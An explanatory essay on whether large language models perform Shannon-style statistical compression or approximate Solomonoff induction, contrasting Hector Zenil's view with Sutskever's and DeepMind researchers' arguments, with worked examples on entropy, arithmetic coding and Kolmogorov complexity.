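# Hector Zenil on statistical and algorithmic compression in large language models

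## Two kinds of compression

Hector Zenil is an associate professor at King's College London who works on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the computer programs that can produce it. On his website, he describes his current aim as helping machine learning see beyond statistical patterns. He accepts that compression and intelligence are connected, but disputes whether large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, do the kind of compression that intelligence requires. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that next-token training alone does not lead models to do this kind of compression. It rewards a model for matching the statistics of its data, and searching for the short programs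 behind the data would be a further operation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and researchers at Google DeepMind have used the same mathematics as Zenil to defend the compression view of language models that he argues against.

### Statistical compression

A lossless compressor turns a file into a shorter one from which a receiver can recover the original exactly. Statistical compression does this by giving short codes to probable symbols and long codes to rare ones. Claude Shannon found the limit of the method in 1948. If a source emits each symbol x with probability p(x), its entropy is

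H = Σ p(x) · log2(1/p(x)),

and no code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity uses fewer bits per symbol on average.

Suppose a source emits A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. A code that ignores these frequencies needs two bits per symbol. A better one writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses these four codewords to show why separators are unnecessary. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the stream 0111010110 can only be decoded as ADABC. The average length is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per symbol, which equals the source's entropy because every probability is a power of one half.

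Real probabilities are rarely so tidy, and they change with context: in English, "u" is far more likely after "q" than after "w". Arithmetic coding handles both problems. The sender and receiver share a predictor. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities, keeps the part for the actual next symbol, and repeats the process within that part. For the message BAD, B's part is the interval from 0.5 to 0.75. A's part is the first half of that, from 0.5 to 0.625, and D's part is the last eighth of A's, from 0.609375 to 0.625. The final width is 1/64, the product of the three probabilities, and six bits (100111) are enough to identify the interval. The receiver uses the same predictor to make the same divisions and recover the symbols.

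A message x takes −log2 p(x) bits to encode, where p(x) is the probability that the predictor assigns to the whole message. Rounding adds a bit or two in total, however long the message is.

The method also works with a bad predictor, but the encoded message is longer on average. Suppose the coder for the four-symbol source reverses the true frequencies, assigning a probability of one half to D, a quarter to C, and an eighth each to A and B. It then uses an average of 2.625 bits per symbol, more than the 2 bits needed without compression. This average is the cross-entropy, calculated using the true frequencies as weights and the predictor's probabilities inside the logarithm. It exceeds the entropy by 0.875 bits here, and the two are equal only when the predictor's probabilities match the source's.

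Cross-entropy is also what developers minimise when they train a language model to predict the next token. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that a lower training loss therefore means a shorter compressed file, at least for a receiver who already has the model. Zenil and colleagues agree on this point and state the same identity.

### Algorithmic compression

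Shannon's theory starts with a source and its probabilities. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently started instead with a single object, x, and the shortest program that outputs x and halts. The length of that program in bits is the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), defined relative to a fixed universal machine, one that can run any program. Algorithmic compression replaces x with that shortest program.

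The definition seems to depend on the choice of machine, and it does, but only up to a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain the point with two programming languages. Anyone who has a short Java program for x can turn it into a LISP program by putting a Java-to-LISP compiler in front of it, so the LISP complexity of x exceeds the Java complexity by at most the cost of that compiler, and the same holds in the other direction. This is the invariance theorem: for universal machines U and V,

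K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c depends on the two machines and never on x. For a gigabyte of data c hardly matters. For a string of twenty bits it can swamp everything else, and Zenil and colleagues concede that the constant can be substantial for short objects. The concession matters for Zenil, whose own estimates of complexity start from short strings.

A second quantity comes from feeding the machine coin tosses in place of a program. A given program p of length |p| turns up with probability 2^−|p|, so the chance that the machine prints x is

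m(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p that output x.

This is the algorithmic probability of x. Bédard shows that the sum grows to infinity unless programs mark their own ends, so that no program is the beginning of another.

The shortest program alone contributes 2^−K(x), so m(x) is at least that large. It could in principle be much larger, since many programs may print the same string. Bédard imagines a string with three programs of the minimum length and four that are one bit longer. Together these seven contribute 5 · 2^−K(x), which moves −log2 m(x) about 2.3 bits below K(x). The coding theorem says that such gaps never grow beyond a fixed bound:

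K(x) = −log2 m(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error that stays below some constant for every x. A string that random programs print often must therefore have a short program. Zenil's Coding Theorem Method, which runs very many small programs and counts their outputs, takes its name and its justification from this result.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a second program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program would consist of the routine for K, some fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits. If the routine and the instructions take 10,000 bits, a program of roughly 10,040 bits would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The argument is related to Berry's paradox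 about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in nineteen syllables. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), but no general procedure can certify that no shorter program exists, because some of the shorter candidates never halt.

### Prediction by a mixture of programs

Solomonoff wanted a theory of prediction. His method, Solomonoff induction, keeps every program consistent with the data so far, gives each a weight of 2^(−length in bits), and predicts the next symbol by adding up the weights of the programs that predict each possibility. After 01010101, a program that repeats 01 forever predicts a 0. A program that prints those eight bits and then only 1s also fits the data, but if it is ten bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the weight.

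The programs may also output probabilities in place of definite symbols. In that form, which Delétang and colleagues give, the mixture assigns to a sequence x the probability

S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) · q(x),

where q runs over all programmable predictors and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Because S(x) is at least as large as any single term of the sum, −log2 S(x) is at most −log2 q(x) + ℓ(q). If a predictor of 1,000 bits happens to describe the source perfectly, the mixture wastes at most 1,000 bits compared with it over the entire sequence. After a million symbols that comes to a thousandth of a bit per symbol. The guarantee holds for every computable source at once, and the price is that nobody can compute the mixture.

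Marcus Hutter extended the scheme from prediction to action with AIXI, an ideal agent. AIXI gives each program that could be producing its observations and rewards a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable too, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

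### Three strings of a million bits

The two kinds of compression give different results on simple examples. In the table, the statistical coder is an arithmetic coder whose predictor learns from the data how often each bit follows the few bits before it.

| String | Statistical coder | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0s and 1s | a few dozen bits | about 30 bits to state the length, plus a short fixed routine |
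| Binary digits of pi | about 1,000,000 bits | about 30 bits to state the length, plus a somewhat longer fixed routine |
| Coin tosses | about 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |

A coder that counted only single symbols could not compress the alternating string, because 0s and 1s are equally common in it. A predictor that uses the preceding bit soon learns that 1 follows 0 and 0 follows 1, after which each further bit adds almost nothing to the compressed length.

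This approach compresses the digits of pi no better than random digits because, as far as anyone has counted, they occur with the same frequencies. In Bédard's decimal example, a code for single digits takes 4 bits per digit. Grouping the digits in threes reduces this to 3.33, but larger groups cannot get below 3.32, the minimum for random digits. A sender could instead transmit the formula 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) and the number of digits wanted. This series converges too slowly for anyone to compute a million digits by summing it, but that doesn't affect K(x), which measures a program's length and not its running time.

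Neither method helps with the coin tosses, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. At most about one string in a million of any given length has a program at least twenty bits shorter than the string itself.

Zenil and Narsis Kiani wrote a similar example, a single line of code that Zenil calls his proudest. It grows a network step by step. The list of how many links each node has shows almost the highest possible entropy, while the table of which nodes are linked shows almost the lowest, although either one is enough to rebuild the network. The entropy therefore depends on how the network is written down, even though the same short program generates it.

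These examples depend on what the predictor is allowed to contain. Arithmetic coding works with any predictor, and one that computed pi would give each correct digit a probability close to 1 and shrink the file to almost nothing. The contrast is between predictors that estimate frequencies and predictors that contain the rule generating the data. This is a serious qualification for neural networks, and Zenil and colleagues allow that a network could learn an algorithm.

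### Where the two notions meet

A theorem that Grünwald and Vitányi set out ties entropy to Kolmogorov complexity. Let P be a computable source, meaning that a program can calculate P(x) to any desired precision, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest such program. Then

0 ≤ (expected K(x)) − H(P) ≤ K(P) + O(1).

The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest programs are themselves a decodable code, and Shannon's limit applies to every such code. The right-hand one holds because a program can produce x from a description of P followed by the code for x that P implies. The description takes K(P) bits and the code about −log2 P(x), which averages out at the entropy. Shannon's sender and receiver don't need the description because they already know the source.

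Describing a simple source takes very few extra bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss, or about 469,000 bits for a million tosses. A program that describes the coin needs little more than the bias and the number of tosses. The average complexity of the outcomes is therefore very close to 469,000 bits, and the two theories agree for practical purposes.

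Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity agree on average, but this implies little about a particular string. A million tosses of a fair coin could in principle produce the first million binary digits of pi, and the source would still have an entropy of a million bits. A source that can emit only those digits has an entropy of zero. Neither figure measures the information in the string itself. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even though each message can be arbitrarily complex. The theorem still holds because K(P) includes the complexity of the messages. Kolmogorov had this difficulty in mind when he remarked that the probabilistic definition suits "a stream of congratulatory telegrams" but does not obviously suit a novel.

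The theorem also assumes that P is given. In practice, as Grünwald and Vitányi note, P is often unknown, and it may be uncomputable or not exist at all. This matters because, by the left-hand inequality, programs cannot on average compress better than a coder that has the true source. The program for pi beats a coder only when that coder treats the digits, which follow a fixed rule, as random. Nobody can write down the source of human writing, so a language model has to estimate it from samples. The theorem does not determine whether training for lower cross-entropy will recover the rules behind the text or only its frequencies.

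## The case that language models compress in the way intelligence needs

Ilya Sutskever has argued that a network can learn more than frequencies, because training is a search for programs. He made this argument in "An Observation on Generalization", a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* transcribes the talk.

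### Compression as a theory of learning

Sutskever began by asking why learning without labels should work. When every training example comes with its correct answer, a three-line proof shows that a model that fits its examples, and has fewer degrees of freedom than there are examples, will also do well on new examples from the same source. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for unsupervised learning, which includes next-token prediction. Developers reduce the prediction error, but they want a model that can translate or answer questions, and it isn't obvious why reducing the error should produce those abilities.

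His explanation starts with two files, X and Y, and a good compressor C. Joining the files before compressing them should not cost extra:

|C(XY)| ≤ |C(X)| + |C(Y)|.

Any saving from compressing two files together comes from structure they share. Suppose X is a library of English text and Y is more English text in a substitution cipher, where each letter stands for another. A good enough compressor would use the letter mapping to apply the regularities it found in X to Y. If Y holds the data for a task a developer cares about, the saving measures how much the unlabelled data in X helps with that task.

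Sutskever then asked how much help the best possible compressor could extract. His slides, which *Ilya Sutskever: An Observation on Generalization* reproduces, answer with Kolmogorov complexity. For every computable compressor C,

K(X) < |C(X)| + K(C) + O(1),

where K(C) is the length of the shortest program for C. The proof takes one step. C's decompressor followed by C's output is already a program for X, so the shortest program cannot be much longer than that. The same reasoning applies to K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can read X. A compressor that reached K(Y|X) would get everything out of X that could help with Y.

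Networks have no good way to take in a whole training corpus as an input. Sutskever therefore replaced conditional compression with joint compression, which the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity justifies:

K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + O(log n),

where n is the combined length. Anyone who compresses both files pays for X in any case, and what remains is the conditional cost of Y. Training on a pooled dataset is joint compression in practice, since the total log-loss is the cost of encoding all the data. Sutskever attached two conditions: the model must not overfit, and the full cost includes its parameters.

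The final step of the argument connects K, which is uncomputable, to real networks. A network with many layers is a circuit that can run small programs. Stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, searches among the programs the network can express. Larger networks can express more programs, so they should come closer to the ideal compressor.

This step is an analogy, and Sutskever presented it as one, saying it explains training "if you squint hard enough". According to the notes accompanying the slides, he said in the discussion afterwards that the largest difference was in the search. K depends on every possible program, whereas gradient descent moves in small steps from its current position. Networks tend to keep what they learn early, and the order of the data affects the result.

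He also conceded that GPT models can be explained without the theory, since they might simply continue the patterns in a document. He turned to images for separate evidence. In 2020 OpenAI trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next pixel, then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activations. As pixel prediction improved, the classifier became more accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. Better prediction therefore produced features useful for another task, as the theory requires, but the result doesn't show that the network had found short programs. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", so he evidently doesn't think present training comes close to the ideal.

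### A trained model is a program

The inequality on Sutskever's slides applies directly to language models. Take a trained model, an arithmetic decoder and the encoded version of a text x. Together these parts make up a program that outputs x, so

K(x) ≤ (bits for the weights) + (bits for the decoder) − log2 p(x) + a small overhead.

Anyone can measure the right-hand side, unlike K(x) itself. If the loss falls and the weights take up no more space, the upper bound on K(x) falls too. In this sense every statistical compressor is also an algorithmic one, but that includes even gzip, whose decompressor and output also form a program. The inequality does not show how close the bound comes to K(x), which is the important question.

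Delétang and colleagues measured the bound for Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. They collected a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and split each into 2,048-byte pieces. The model predicted every piece with its weights frozen, and an arithmetic coder turned the predictions into a compressed file. According to the abstract, Chinchilla reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the PNG image format, and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the FLAC audio format. The results table lists 48.0% and 21.0% for Chinchilla, still well below the PNG and FLAC figures.

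Chinchilla was trained on text. Some websites may have encoded images or sounds as text, but the researchers thought this unlikely. They attributed the result to in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to its input without changing its weights. Compression did improve as the model processed more of each piece. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia lacked this ability, and their "compressed" images were about twice as large as the originals.

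These figures leave out the size of the model, which is the first term of the bound. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and including them brings the total to about 14,000% of the original file. This total is useless as an upper bound on K(x), because a program that prints a stored copy of the file is only slightly larger than the file. Smaller models add less to the total but predict less well, so each dataset has a best model size, which grows with the amount of data. Delétang and colleagues estimate that a large model must compress terabytes of data before it saves more space than its weights take up.

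In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for networks small enough to compete with ordinary compressors when the weights count towards the compressed size. They trained transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images and audio, separately and in combination. On a gigabyte of new data, models of up to 20 million parameters beat both general-purpose and specialised compressors. At two bytes each, 20 million parameters add only 40 megabytes to the compressed size, or 4% of the original gigabyte. The models succeeded only on the kinds of data they were trained on, and the paper describes transfer to unseen modalities as "generally weak", unlike in large models. For example, a model trained on text and photographs could compress photographs from another collection, but not audio.

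The small models had at most 20 million parameters, while the smallest DeepMind model that transferred to new kinds of data had about a billion. A more general ability to compress appears somewhere between those sizes, and it may depend on the training data as well as on size. This matters for the compression view because a compressor that works only on familiar kinds of data might have learned little more than their statistics.

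### Coding during training

A sender can also avoid transmitting the trained weights. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes the procedure. The sender first transmits the training code, which includes the model's starting weights or the means to generate them. The sender then encodes the first batch of text with the untrained model's predictions, trains the model on that batch, encodes the second batch with the updated model, and so on. The receiver decodes the first batch with the same untrained model, then performs the same training step to get the model it needs to decode the second batch. By the end, both have the same trained weights.

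The compressed file contains the training code and the encoded text, with the length of each encoded batch set by the model's log-loss just before it learns from that batch. Suppose a developer trains a model of Chinchilla's size on a trillion tokens, about four terabytes of text, in a single pass, and the loss averages 3 bits per token over the run and finishes at 2.6. Encoding the text with the finished model takes 325 gigabytes, and the weights bring the total to 465. Encoding it during training takes 375 gigabytes plus the training code. The model's poor early predictions add 50 gigabytes, but the file doesn't need to include the 140 gigabytes of weights.

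The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to the length of the program a model provides, because a short training script and the encoded data are enough to rebuild billions of weights. The combined length of script and data is shorter when the model learns quickly. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Ollivier and Blier tested several ways of encoding networks together with their training data. Variational methods, designed to minimise this total, did surprisingly badly, while simple incremental coding gave excellent compression, "vindicating Solomonoff's approach". Fabrice Bellard's compressor nncp uses this method, training its network on the file it is compressing, and held the best result on the Large Text Compression Benchmark when *Llamazip* (2025) appeared.

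*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* makes a similar argument about what a model learns from its context. It shows that the next-token loss of a model that learns in context is the length of an incremental code of this kind, so minimising the loss favours both a good fit to the context and a simple explanation of it. On this account, the training objective already includes a preference for simplicity, which is the core of Solomonoff's theory.

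### Training towards Solomonoff induction

Upper bounds on K(x) apply to individual texts. Several researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, make the stronger claim that next-token training pushes a network towards Solomonoff's method of prediction. Their argument starts with a simpler case, which *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) sets out in general form.

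Suppose a developer trains a network on many sequences of coin tosses, each from a different coin, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. No fixed prediction suits all the coins. After seven heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss that minimises expected log-loss is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or two thirds. Bayes' rule gives the same answer by weighting every possible bias by how well it explains the tosses. A network that reaches the minimum loss must therefore make the same prediction, even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. Genewein and colleagues call such a network an amortised Bayesian predictor, because the heavy computation is done in advance, during training, and the network then produces its prediction in a single pass.

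Small networks learn this. In experiments they review, recurrent networks matched the exact Bayesian predictions for coin flips, and their internal states tracked the numbers of heads and tails. Large networks also matched the exact algorithm for a harder class of sources, in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated the training data with programs instead of the coins. If a universal machine receives random bits as its program, the probability that its output begins with x is Solomonoff's prior, M(x). This resembles the algorithmic probability m(x) but counts every program whose output starts with x. A network that reaches the minimum log-loss on such outputs must therefore predict as Solomonoff induction does. Some programs never halt, so the researchers limited the programs' length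 and running time, which gives a distribution that approaches M as the limits are relaxed.

This training is wasteful because most random programs do nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that they could favour promising programs without losing universality, as long as every finite program kept some chance of appearing and no single infinite program had a positive probability. In their programming language, this raised the share of interesting programs 137-fold. Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and large transformers transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. The theoretical result gives weaker support because it assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the ideal predictor, and a training method that finds it. The researchers themselves call the assumptions about the network and its training unrealistic, and the resulting conclusion tautological.

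Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to language models. Many different processes produce code, mathematics and literature, and a model has to infer which process is at work to predict the next token well. They describe training on such data as training on a "highly biased but approximately universal distribution". *Understanding is Compression* (2024) goes further, claiming that fully trained large models make it possible to bypass the uncomputable Solomonoff prior.

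The argument is least secure where it extends to language models. A Bayesian predictor's prior comes from its training data, so a language model's prior reflects what people have written and how often, whereas Solomonoff's prior depends on program length. The proof that allows a biased prior requires every program to have some chance of appearing, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that human text does not cover the outputs of all programs.

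Proponents' most striking evidence that a model can learn an algorithm through prediction comes from chess. Researchers trained a transformer on positions from ten million games, with evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish 16. Stockfish looks many moves ahead, but the transformer chose its moves without explicit search. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. None of the puzzle positions had occurred in training, so memorization cannot explain the result. However, the model's tournament rating was 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish with a twentieth of a second per move. The network approximated the engine's evaluations well but had not recovered its algorithm exactly.

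### A family of programs from one model

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, connect language models to Solomonoff induction in another way, which requires only a trained model. For a text x, they build a program from the model, the number of decoding steps, a random seed and the arithmetic code for x. The program decodes x and then uses the seed to generate a continuation. Each seed gives a different program, and they call the sum of 2^(−length) over all these programs M̄(x).

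M̄(x) cannot exceed M(x), because M(x) sums the same weights over every program whose output begins with x. A lower loss shortens the arithmetic code, which raises M̄(x) towards M(x). Wan and Mei then divide M̄ for a text plus one more token by M̄ for the text alone. After normalisation, this ratio is approximately the model's own probability for that token. They conclude that next-token prediction is "not merely statistical pattern matching" but approximates optimal inference.

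The construction is valid, but it supports a weaker conclusion. M̄(x) stays below M(x) for any predictor, even a bad one, and the theorem doesn't limit the gap between them. Changing the seed changes only what comes after x, so summing over seeds just multiplies the weight of one description of x by a constant. If a model predicts the binary digits of pi no better than chance, M̄ for the first million digits is at most around 2^(−1,000,000). M is far larger because a short program can generate those digits.

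Wan and Mei also leave the weights out of the program's length by building them into the universal machine. The definition of K permits any universal machine, but the constant in the invariance theorem then has to cover the weights, which take up to 140 gigabytes for a model of Chinchilla's size. Zenil and colleagues object more broadly that low cross-entropy is compatible with Solomonoff induction but does not establish it.

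### Hutter's position

Zenil invokes Marcus Hutter's ideal of intelligence in his case against language models, but Hutter is on the other side of this dispute. Hutter co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*, the work on universal Turing machines and the 2026 review. He also set up the Hutter Prize in 2006, which pays for improved compression of a fixed extract from Wikipedia. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) takes as its premise that compression and intelligence are equivalent. In the review, Genewein and colleagues conclude that large pretrained models do more than match statistics, that they are better described as amortised Bayesian predictors, and that they may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far.

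Hutter and his co-authors qualify this substantially. They split a model's loss into three parts: the unpredictability of the source, the extra loss that even Solomonoff's predictor incurs because it doesn't know the source in advance, and the gap between that predictor and the network. Better networks reduce only the gap, which they call large today and say will never be zero. Transformers have limited context windows and are not universal machines. The transformers that had matched the exact Bayesian algorithm failed badly on sequences four times as long as those in training, while the algorithm works at any length. The likely cause was how transformers represent position, but the failure shows that a network can match an algorithm's predictions in training without being as general.

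The review also cites a direct test of whether large language models are Bayesian. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's forecasts should not drift on average as it extends a sequence with its own samples. The forecasts of leading models did drift. Genewein and colleagues reply that their theory describes a perfectly trained network, so the drift measures how far real models fall short of that ideal. That is a fair reading of the theorem, but such failures cannot refute the theory without a limit on how large the gap may be. Genewein and colleagues list finding practical limits as an open problem.

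Hutter's AIXI must also choose actions, and the review is more cautious about this part. A model trained on records of other people's behaviour learns what tends to follow an action, which can differ from what its own actions would cause. In one set of tests, models could explain the best way to play tic-tac-toe but often failed to play that way, and more expert demonstrations frequently did not help. The review suggests that training would have to include interventions, so that a model could observe the consequences of its own actions.

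## Zenil's argument that next-token training is only statistical compression

Zenil starts from nearly the same premise as Sutskever and Hutter. He wrote a chapter called "Compression is comprehension" for a 2020 volume on Gregory Chaitin's work. According to a summary by Zenil and colleagues, the chapter holds that to understand something is to have a compact generative explanation of it. On his website, Zenil quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who thought that practical approximations to the theory of Chaitin, Kolmogorov and Solomonoff should "make better predictions than anything we have today". Zenil says that Minsky was describing the line of research Zenil himself pursues. His ideal predictor is therefore Solomonoff's, on which Hutter built AIXI.

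The disagreement is over which practical methods approximate this ideal. Zenil's website describes common file compressors as closer to Shannon's entropy than to algorithmic complexity. Zenil and colleagues make the same criticism of attempts to build something like AIXI, which often involve choosing the model that gives the shortest combined code for model and data. In their view, such techniques "fall back into statistical compression", and they argue that next-token training does the same.

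### The cross-entropy argument

The core of the argument is an identity from Shannon's theory. If P is the distribution of the training text and Q is the model's distribution, the expected loss is

H(P,Q) = H(P) + D_KL(P‖Q).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of bits wasted by coding with Q when the data follow P. For the four-symbol source coded with reversed probabilities, it is 0.875 bits per symbol. Training can't change H(P), so it can only reduce the divergence. The divergence is zero when Q equals P, so a perfectly trained model reproduces the distribution its developers supplied.

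Suppose the prompt "2, 4, 6, 8" is followed in the training text by 10 in 70% of cases and by "who", from the cheer "who do we appreciate", in the other 30%. The loss is lowest when the model predicts these continuations with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The lengths of the programs that would generate them make no difference. If the developers filter out most of the cheers and the split becomes 95 to 5, the best prediction becomes 0.95 and 0.05, although the loss function is the same. Zenil and colleagues conclude that much of a model's ability to generalise comes from choices about data and architecture. They want to count these choices as part of the learning system, and say that a process that keeps reshaping the data holds some of the system's intelligence.

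For comparison, they define a next-token predictor that does weight programs. It considers only programs of at most L bits and allows each of them T steps. For a text x, it adds up the weights of the programs whose output begins with x:

M_L,T(x) = Σ 2^−|p|.

The probability of the next token a is M_L,T(xa) divided by the sum of M_L,T(xb) over every possible token b. Suppose x is a string of bits and only three programs fit it, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. The first continues with 0 and the other two with 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8:2:1, so the probability of a 0 is 8/11, or 73%. With a limit of 11 bits, only the first program would count, and the predictor would be certain of a 0. Extra computation therefore changes the prediction by admitting new hypotheses, without new data, whereas training a fixed network for longer only brings it closer to P.

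Developers also use extra computation to train larger networks, which can express more programs. Zenil and colleagues treat this as a change of architecture, outside the objective. That is consistent, but it means their claim about the objective is of little use in predicting what happens when developers scale up the whole system.

Solomonoff's mixture would also eventually copy P, so copying P does not distinguish a language model from Solomonoff induction. Given unlimited text from a computable source, the mixture loses only a fixed number of bits to P in total, so it would also settle on 70% and 30%. The two differ when data are scarce. Many networks can fit a finite training set equally well and still disagree about an unfamiliar prompt. Solomonoff induction favours the shorter program, whereas cross-entropy doesn't rank them, so the outcome depends on the architecture, the starting weights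 and gradient descent, which are the components Sutskever's argument is about. The identity doesn't refute him, but it shows that if networks do prefer short programs, the loss function alone doesn't explain why.

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* argues that the loss itself favors simplicity, but the training data determine which patterns get short codes. When the data come from random programs, as in the experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues, the frequent patterns are the ones that short programs produce, and a model that matches the data distribution P approximates Solomonoff's predictor. Genewein and colleagues think that human text is diverse enough to have a similar effect. The cross-entropy identity cannot be used to tell whether they are right, because it holds for every P.

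### Why good compression is weak evidence

LZW, a widely used compressor, builds a dictionary of strings from the file and replaces later occurrences with short references. It compresses repetitive files well, and short programs can often generate such files too. But LZW doesn't search for programs or weight them by length. Its compression rate can get close to a source's entropy rate, the average information per symbol over long stretches, even when the compressed size of a particular file is far from that file's Kolmogorov complexity.

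Zenil and colleagues accept that anything approximating Solomonoff induction must compress well, since a general predictor should exploit any visible regularities. But they argue that purely statistical methods also compress well. They also see a risk of circularity if researchers use LZW to decide which strings are simple and then find that a neural predictor favours those strings. The agreement may show only that both methods detect repetition.

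They propose comparing sequences that have similar statistics but shortest programs of different lengths. The binary digits of pi and a record of coin tosses are one such pair, but testers would need less famous sequences because a language model may have memorised pi.

Some researchers hope to avoid choosing a reference machine by using neural predictors. Zenil and colleagues reply that a network has its own restricted language built into its architecture, where it is harder to inspect, and that "Opacity does not confer universality." A universal machine, by contrast, can express every computable rule, and the invariance theorem limits how much the choice between two such machines can matter.

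### Replies to the compression view

Zenil and colleagues respond directly to the DeepMind paper only briefly, near the end. They accept that Delétang and colleagues relate likelihood to coding efficiency, but deny that better compression establishes "algorithmic comprehension". The weak-test argument implies that Chinchilla's predictions captured more of the structure of images and speech than PNG and FLAC do, but it leaves open whether the model found anything like the programs that generated them.

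Zenil and colleagues are more critical of *Lossless data compression by large models* (2024), another version of *Understanding is Compression*. In it, Li, Huang and colleagues write that language models "may be seen to approximate the uncomputable Solomonoff induction". Zenil and colleagues say that this doesn't follow from compression results. They also reject a claim to have surpassed Shannon's bound. A compressor that outperforms existing ones has a better model of the source, but Shannon's limit still applies to it.

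They also object, less convincingly, that this kind of compression is difficult to compare because it is lossy. DeepMind used the model's weights to supply predictions to an arithmetic coder, which recovers every file exactly. The weights are a lossy record of the training text, since nobody can reconstruct trillions of tokens from them alone, but the word "lossy" in the title of the 2026 paper is misleading as a description of what DeepMind tested.

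The paper doesn't discuss Sutskever's theory and cites him only as a co-author of the GPT-3 paper. Zenil's work on SuperARC, a test in which models must give a short program or formula that reproduces a sequence, does cite the Berkeley talk. The cross-entropy argument applies only partly to Sutskever's theory, because the theory relies on the network and the search as well as the loss.

Zenil and colleagues reply to Wan and Mei in more detail. Wan and Mei built a family of programs from a trained model and showed that its total weight stays below Solomonoff's M(x) and rises as the loss falls. Zenil and colleagues accept this construction but point out that it adds an arithmetic coder, an encoding of programs and a universal machine to the trained network, so the algorithmic structure doesn't come from the loss alone. A rising lower bound also doesn't have to approach the quantity it bounds.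 According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that the constructed prior is already close to Solomonoff's. That assumption is fair in a conditional theorem, but the dispute is about whether it holds for real models.

### How much of the title survives

Zenil and colleagues concede that a capable network "may learn a bounded algorithmic procedure internally", but call this an additional capability that neither the loss nor the network's output layer guarantees. This is compatible with their argument that next-token training does not entail Solomonoff induction. But the paper's title says that language models are statistical compressors and are not Solomonoff estimators. That is a claim about trained networks, and only tests of those networks can support it. The later version adds measurements on 26 models for this purpose.

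The disagreement with other researchers is also narrower than it first appears. The abstract and conclusion both say that the results contradict recent literature describing language models as Solomonoff estimators, but the conclusion also says that they do not contradict Wan and Mei once readers separate the loss from the rest of their construction.

The claim also covers fewer systems than it once did. Zenil and colleagues say that frontier developers have adopted neurosymbolic approaches, in systems including Fable and Astra, and that these are "no longer purely statistical LLMs". Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbolic structures, such as programs or equations. Zenil and colleagues' criterion is whether a system constructs and tests such structures, which they say a neural network could do without a separate symbolic module. That is a sensible definition,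 but it makes the thesis harder to test, because a defender can reclassify a language model that discovers a rule as more than a statistical model. Zenil and colleagues do say that sustained, independently verified improvement by a system that only matches distributions would count against their view. To recognise such a case, researchers would need a way to tell that the network wasn't constructing mechanisms internally.

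The January 2026 version made a stronger claim, that models trained to minimise this divergence "cannot infer or extrapolate underlying mechanisms". The later concession contradicts this. The January version also placed generative AI on the analytic side of Kant's distinction between analytic judgements, which only make explicit what a concept already contains, and synthetic ones, which add something new. The later version keeps the distinction as an analogy and states that it isn't a theorem about machine learning.

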